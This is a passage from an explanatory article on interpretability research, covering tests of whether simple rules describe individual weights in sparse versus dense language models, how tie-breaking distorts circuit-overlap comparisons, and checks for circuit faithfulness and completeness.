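Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's test of single weights avoids cancellation among removed nodes, because it removes only one weight and leaves the rest of the model intact. Two numbers measure how well the language model's rule describes when the weight matters:

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight on only where the rule holds − normal loss) / (loss with the weight off − normal loss)

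inverse = 1 − (loss with the weight on only where the rule fails − normal loss) / (loss with the weight off − normal loss)

A good rule has a recovery near 1 and an inverse near 0. The score is the lower of the recovery and 1 minus the inverse, and a weight passes if its score is at least 0.75.

Suppose the model's normal loss is 2.000, and turning the weight off raises it to 2.010. Turning the weight back on only where the rule holds gives 2.002, so the recovery is 1 − 0.002/0.010 = 0.8. Turning it on only where the rule fails gives 2.009, so the inverse is 1 − 0.009/0.010 = 0.1. The score is the lower of the recovery (0.8) and one minus the inverse (0.9), so the weight passes with a score of 0.8.

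A rule that selected tokens at random would do much worse. If it selected 40% of them, it would recover about 40% of the lost performance and score about 0.4. No rule may cover more than half of the tokens, so random rules should score at most about 0.5.

As the earlier table showed, rules that held up on new text were at least six times as common in the two sparse models as in the two dense ones. Drori trained the pair of story models in that comparison. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects had such rules. Between 85% and 90% of the differences between weights' scores persisted across text samples in the sparse models, compared with 47% in the dense model Pythia-70m. These results are good evidence that sparse training itself makes weights easier to describe, and they don't depend on the search that Drori criticised.

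But even a reliable rule describes only part of what a weight does. One rule for a weight in Gao and colleagues' model was that the current token is "import" or "from". A reader can't tell from this rule which predictions the weight makes more likely, or how it works with other weights. Another unit in the same model responds mostly to numbers, and the rules for its nine input weights include separate ones for numbers with one, two and three digits. To predict the unit's output, a reader would also need to know the sizes of the signals and how they combine.

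The test also misses some weights that may have a clear role. Its rules are short pieces of Python code that look at nearby tokens, so they can't easily express ideas such as "this phrase refers to a person". For one weight, which stops the model from closing a quotation too early, the best rule scored −0.98 when rules could look only at the current token, and 0.83 when they could also look back up to eight tokens. The choice of language model changed the share of weights that passed by up to 30 percentage points, although sparse models always did better. A weight may also fail because another weight does the same job, so removing either one alone changes little.

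All the new text was of the same kind as the text used to write the rules. Friedman and colleagues' simplified models also did well under those conditions, so the rules still need testing on different kinds of text.

### Do two networks share a circuit?

OpenAI hopes that researchers can use circuits in sparse models to learn what to look for in dense ones. This requires the two kinds of network to solve problems in similar ways. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, found that the conclusion about whether they do can depend on a detail as small as how a program breaks ties.

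They trained transformers with about 416 million parameters to predict the next step in short logical proofs written in Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check. They compared a dense network with one that had 75% of its weights at zero. For each task and each network, they listed the ten attention heads with the most circuit connections. To measure overlap, they divided the number of heads on both lists by the number on at least one.

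The average overlap was 0.666, about what two lists of ten heads would have if they shared eight. But many heads had equal scores, and the program broke ties by the heads' order in the network, so it tended to pick the same ones both times. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, with the same networks, circuits and scores, the overlap fell to 0.028, or about one shared head in every two comparisons.

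Other comparisons also showed little overlap. The overlap between groups of connections was 0.163, compared with 0.155 for groups drawn at random in proportion to their scores. A separate analysis that scored single weights had no ties among its top ten heads and gave an overlap of 0.006, about the level expected by chance.

Low overlap doesn't prove that the networks use different methods. Nothing in training requires head 5 in one network to do the same job as head 5 in another. In one pair of examples, the dense and sparse networks followed broadly the same steps from input to answer but used different components. Anyone claiming that two networks share a circuit therefore has to specify whether they share the same components or the same sequence of steps.

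Even circuits from a single network are hard to compare. When Sheng and Fu repeated the extraction on the same network, the groups of connections overlapped by 0.78–0.80, only slightly more than the 0.75–0.77 that random selection gave for the sparse network.

The results also depend on which parts count as a circuit. Sheng and Fu extracted a compact version with only attention outputs and MLP units, and two broader versions that included queries, keys and other connections. Size comparisons were fairly stable within each version. For example, when they ranked networks with different training histories by circuit size, the order stayed the same whether they treated queries and keys together or separately. But in one of the broader versions, the order changed when they raised the permitted loss from 0.04 to 0.08.

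The extraction did find nodes that affected accuracy. In the sparse network, Sheng and Fu removed the nodes that were in the circuit for a proof combining several rules but not in the circuits for the separate rules. Accuracy on the combined proofs fell from 97.5–100% to 29.5–94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the separate rules stayed at 99.5% or higher. A circuit can therefore help predict what a network will get wrong, even if it isn't the only possible circuit.

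### Checks for a readable circuit

The most convincing check is to use a circuit to predict something surprising about the full network, then run the network to test the prediction. The inputs should include cases where competing explanations disagree, such as those with two people of the same sex. Researchers can also search for failures systematically. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) judged three published circuits on the inputs where their outputs differed most from the full network's, because an average can hide a few large errors.

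Researchers should also run the same search where there is no real circuit to find. Drori's nonsense task is one such control, and a network with random weights is another. Drori cites earlier work in which similar searches found parts of random networks that did well on image tasks. If a control produces a circuit about as small and accurate as the proposed one, the proposed circuit's size and accuracy are poor evidence that the original network works that way.

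A circuit should also be complete, meaning that removing it from the full network destroys the behaviour. Among the 16 predictions that Korznikov and colleagues studied, keeping only 20 units preserved at least 95% of the predicted word's probability in 14 cases, but removing those units cut the probability to a fifth or less in only 11. For some words, such as "mirror", other units could evidently produce the same answer, so the circuit was incomplete.

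The conclusion that a circuit describes the original network should still hold when researchers change how they remove parts of the network. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* identifies six ways these removal experiments commonly differ. It retests three published circuits, including one for predicting "Mary" in sentences about Mary and John, and finds two of them much less faithful than reported.

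*Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) shows that the measured effect of pruning on circuit size can depend on how the test replaces nodes outside the circuit. It compared circuits in an image transformer before and after pruning with Wanda. When it replaced those nodes with their averages, circuits in the version with 90% of its weights removed took up 1.46 percentage points more of the network's nodes than circuits in the dense version. When it used values from images of other classes, the difference was 0.18 points, too small to distinguish from zero. With 70% of the weights removed, the circuits were larger by either method. Pruning therefore did not make this network's circuits smaller, but most of the apparent increase at 90% came from the choice of replacement values.

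Each node's description should hold in the full network as well as in the circuit, and the search should give similar explanations from different random starting points. Sheng and Fu recommend that researchers report the rules for extracting circuits and breaking ties, the permitted loss and the result of random selection. Without those details, a reader can't tell whether an overlap of 0.666 comes from the two networks themselves or from the order in which a program lists their heads.
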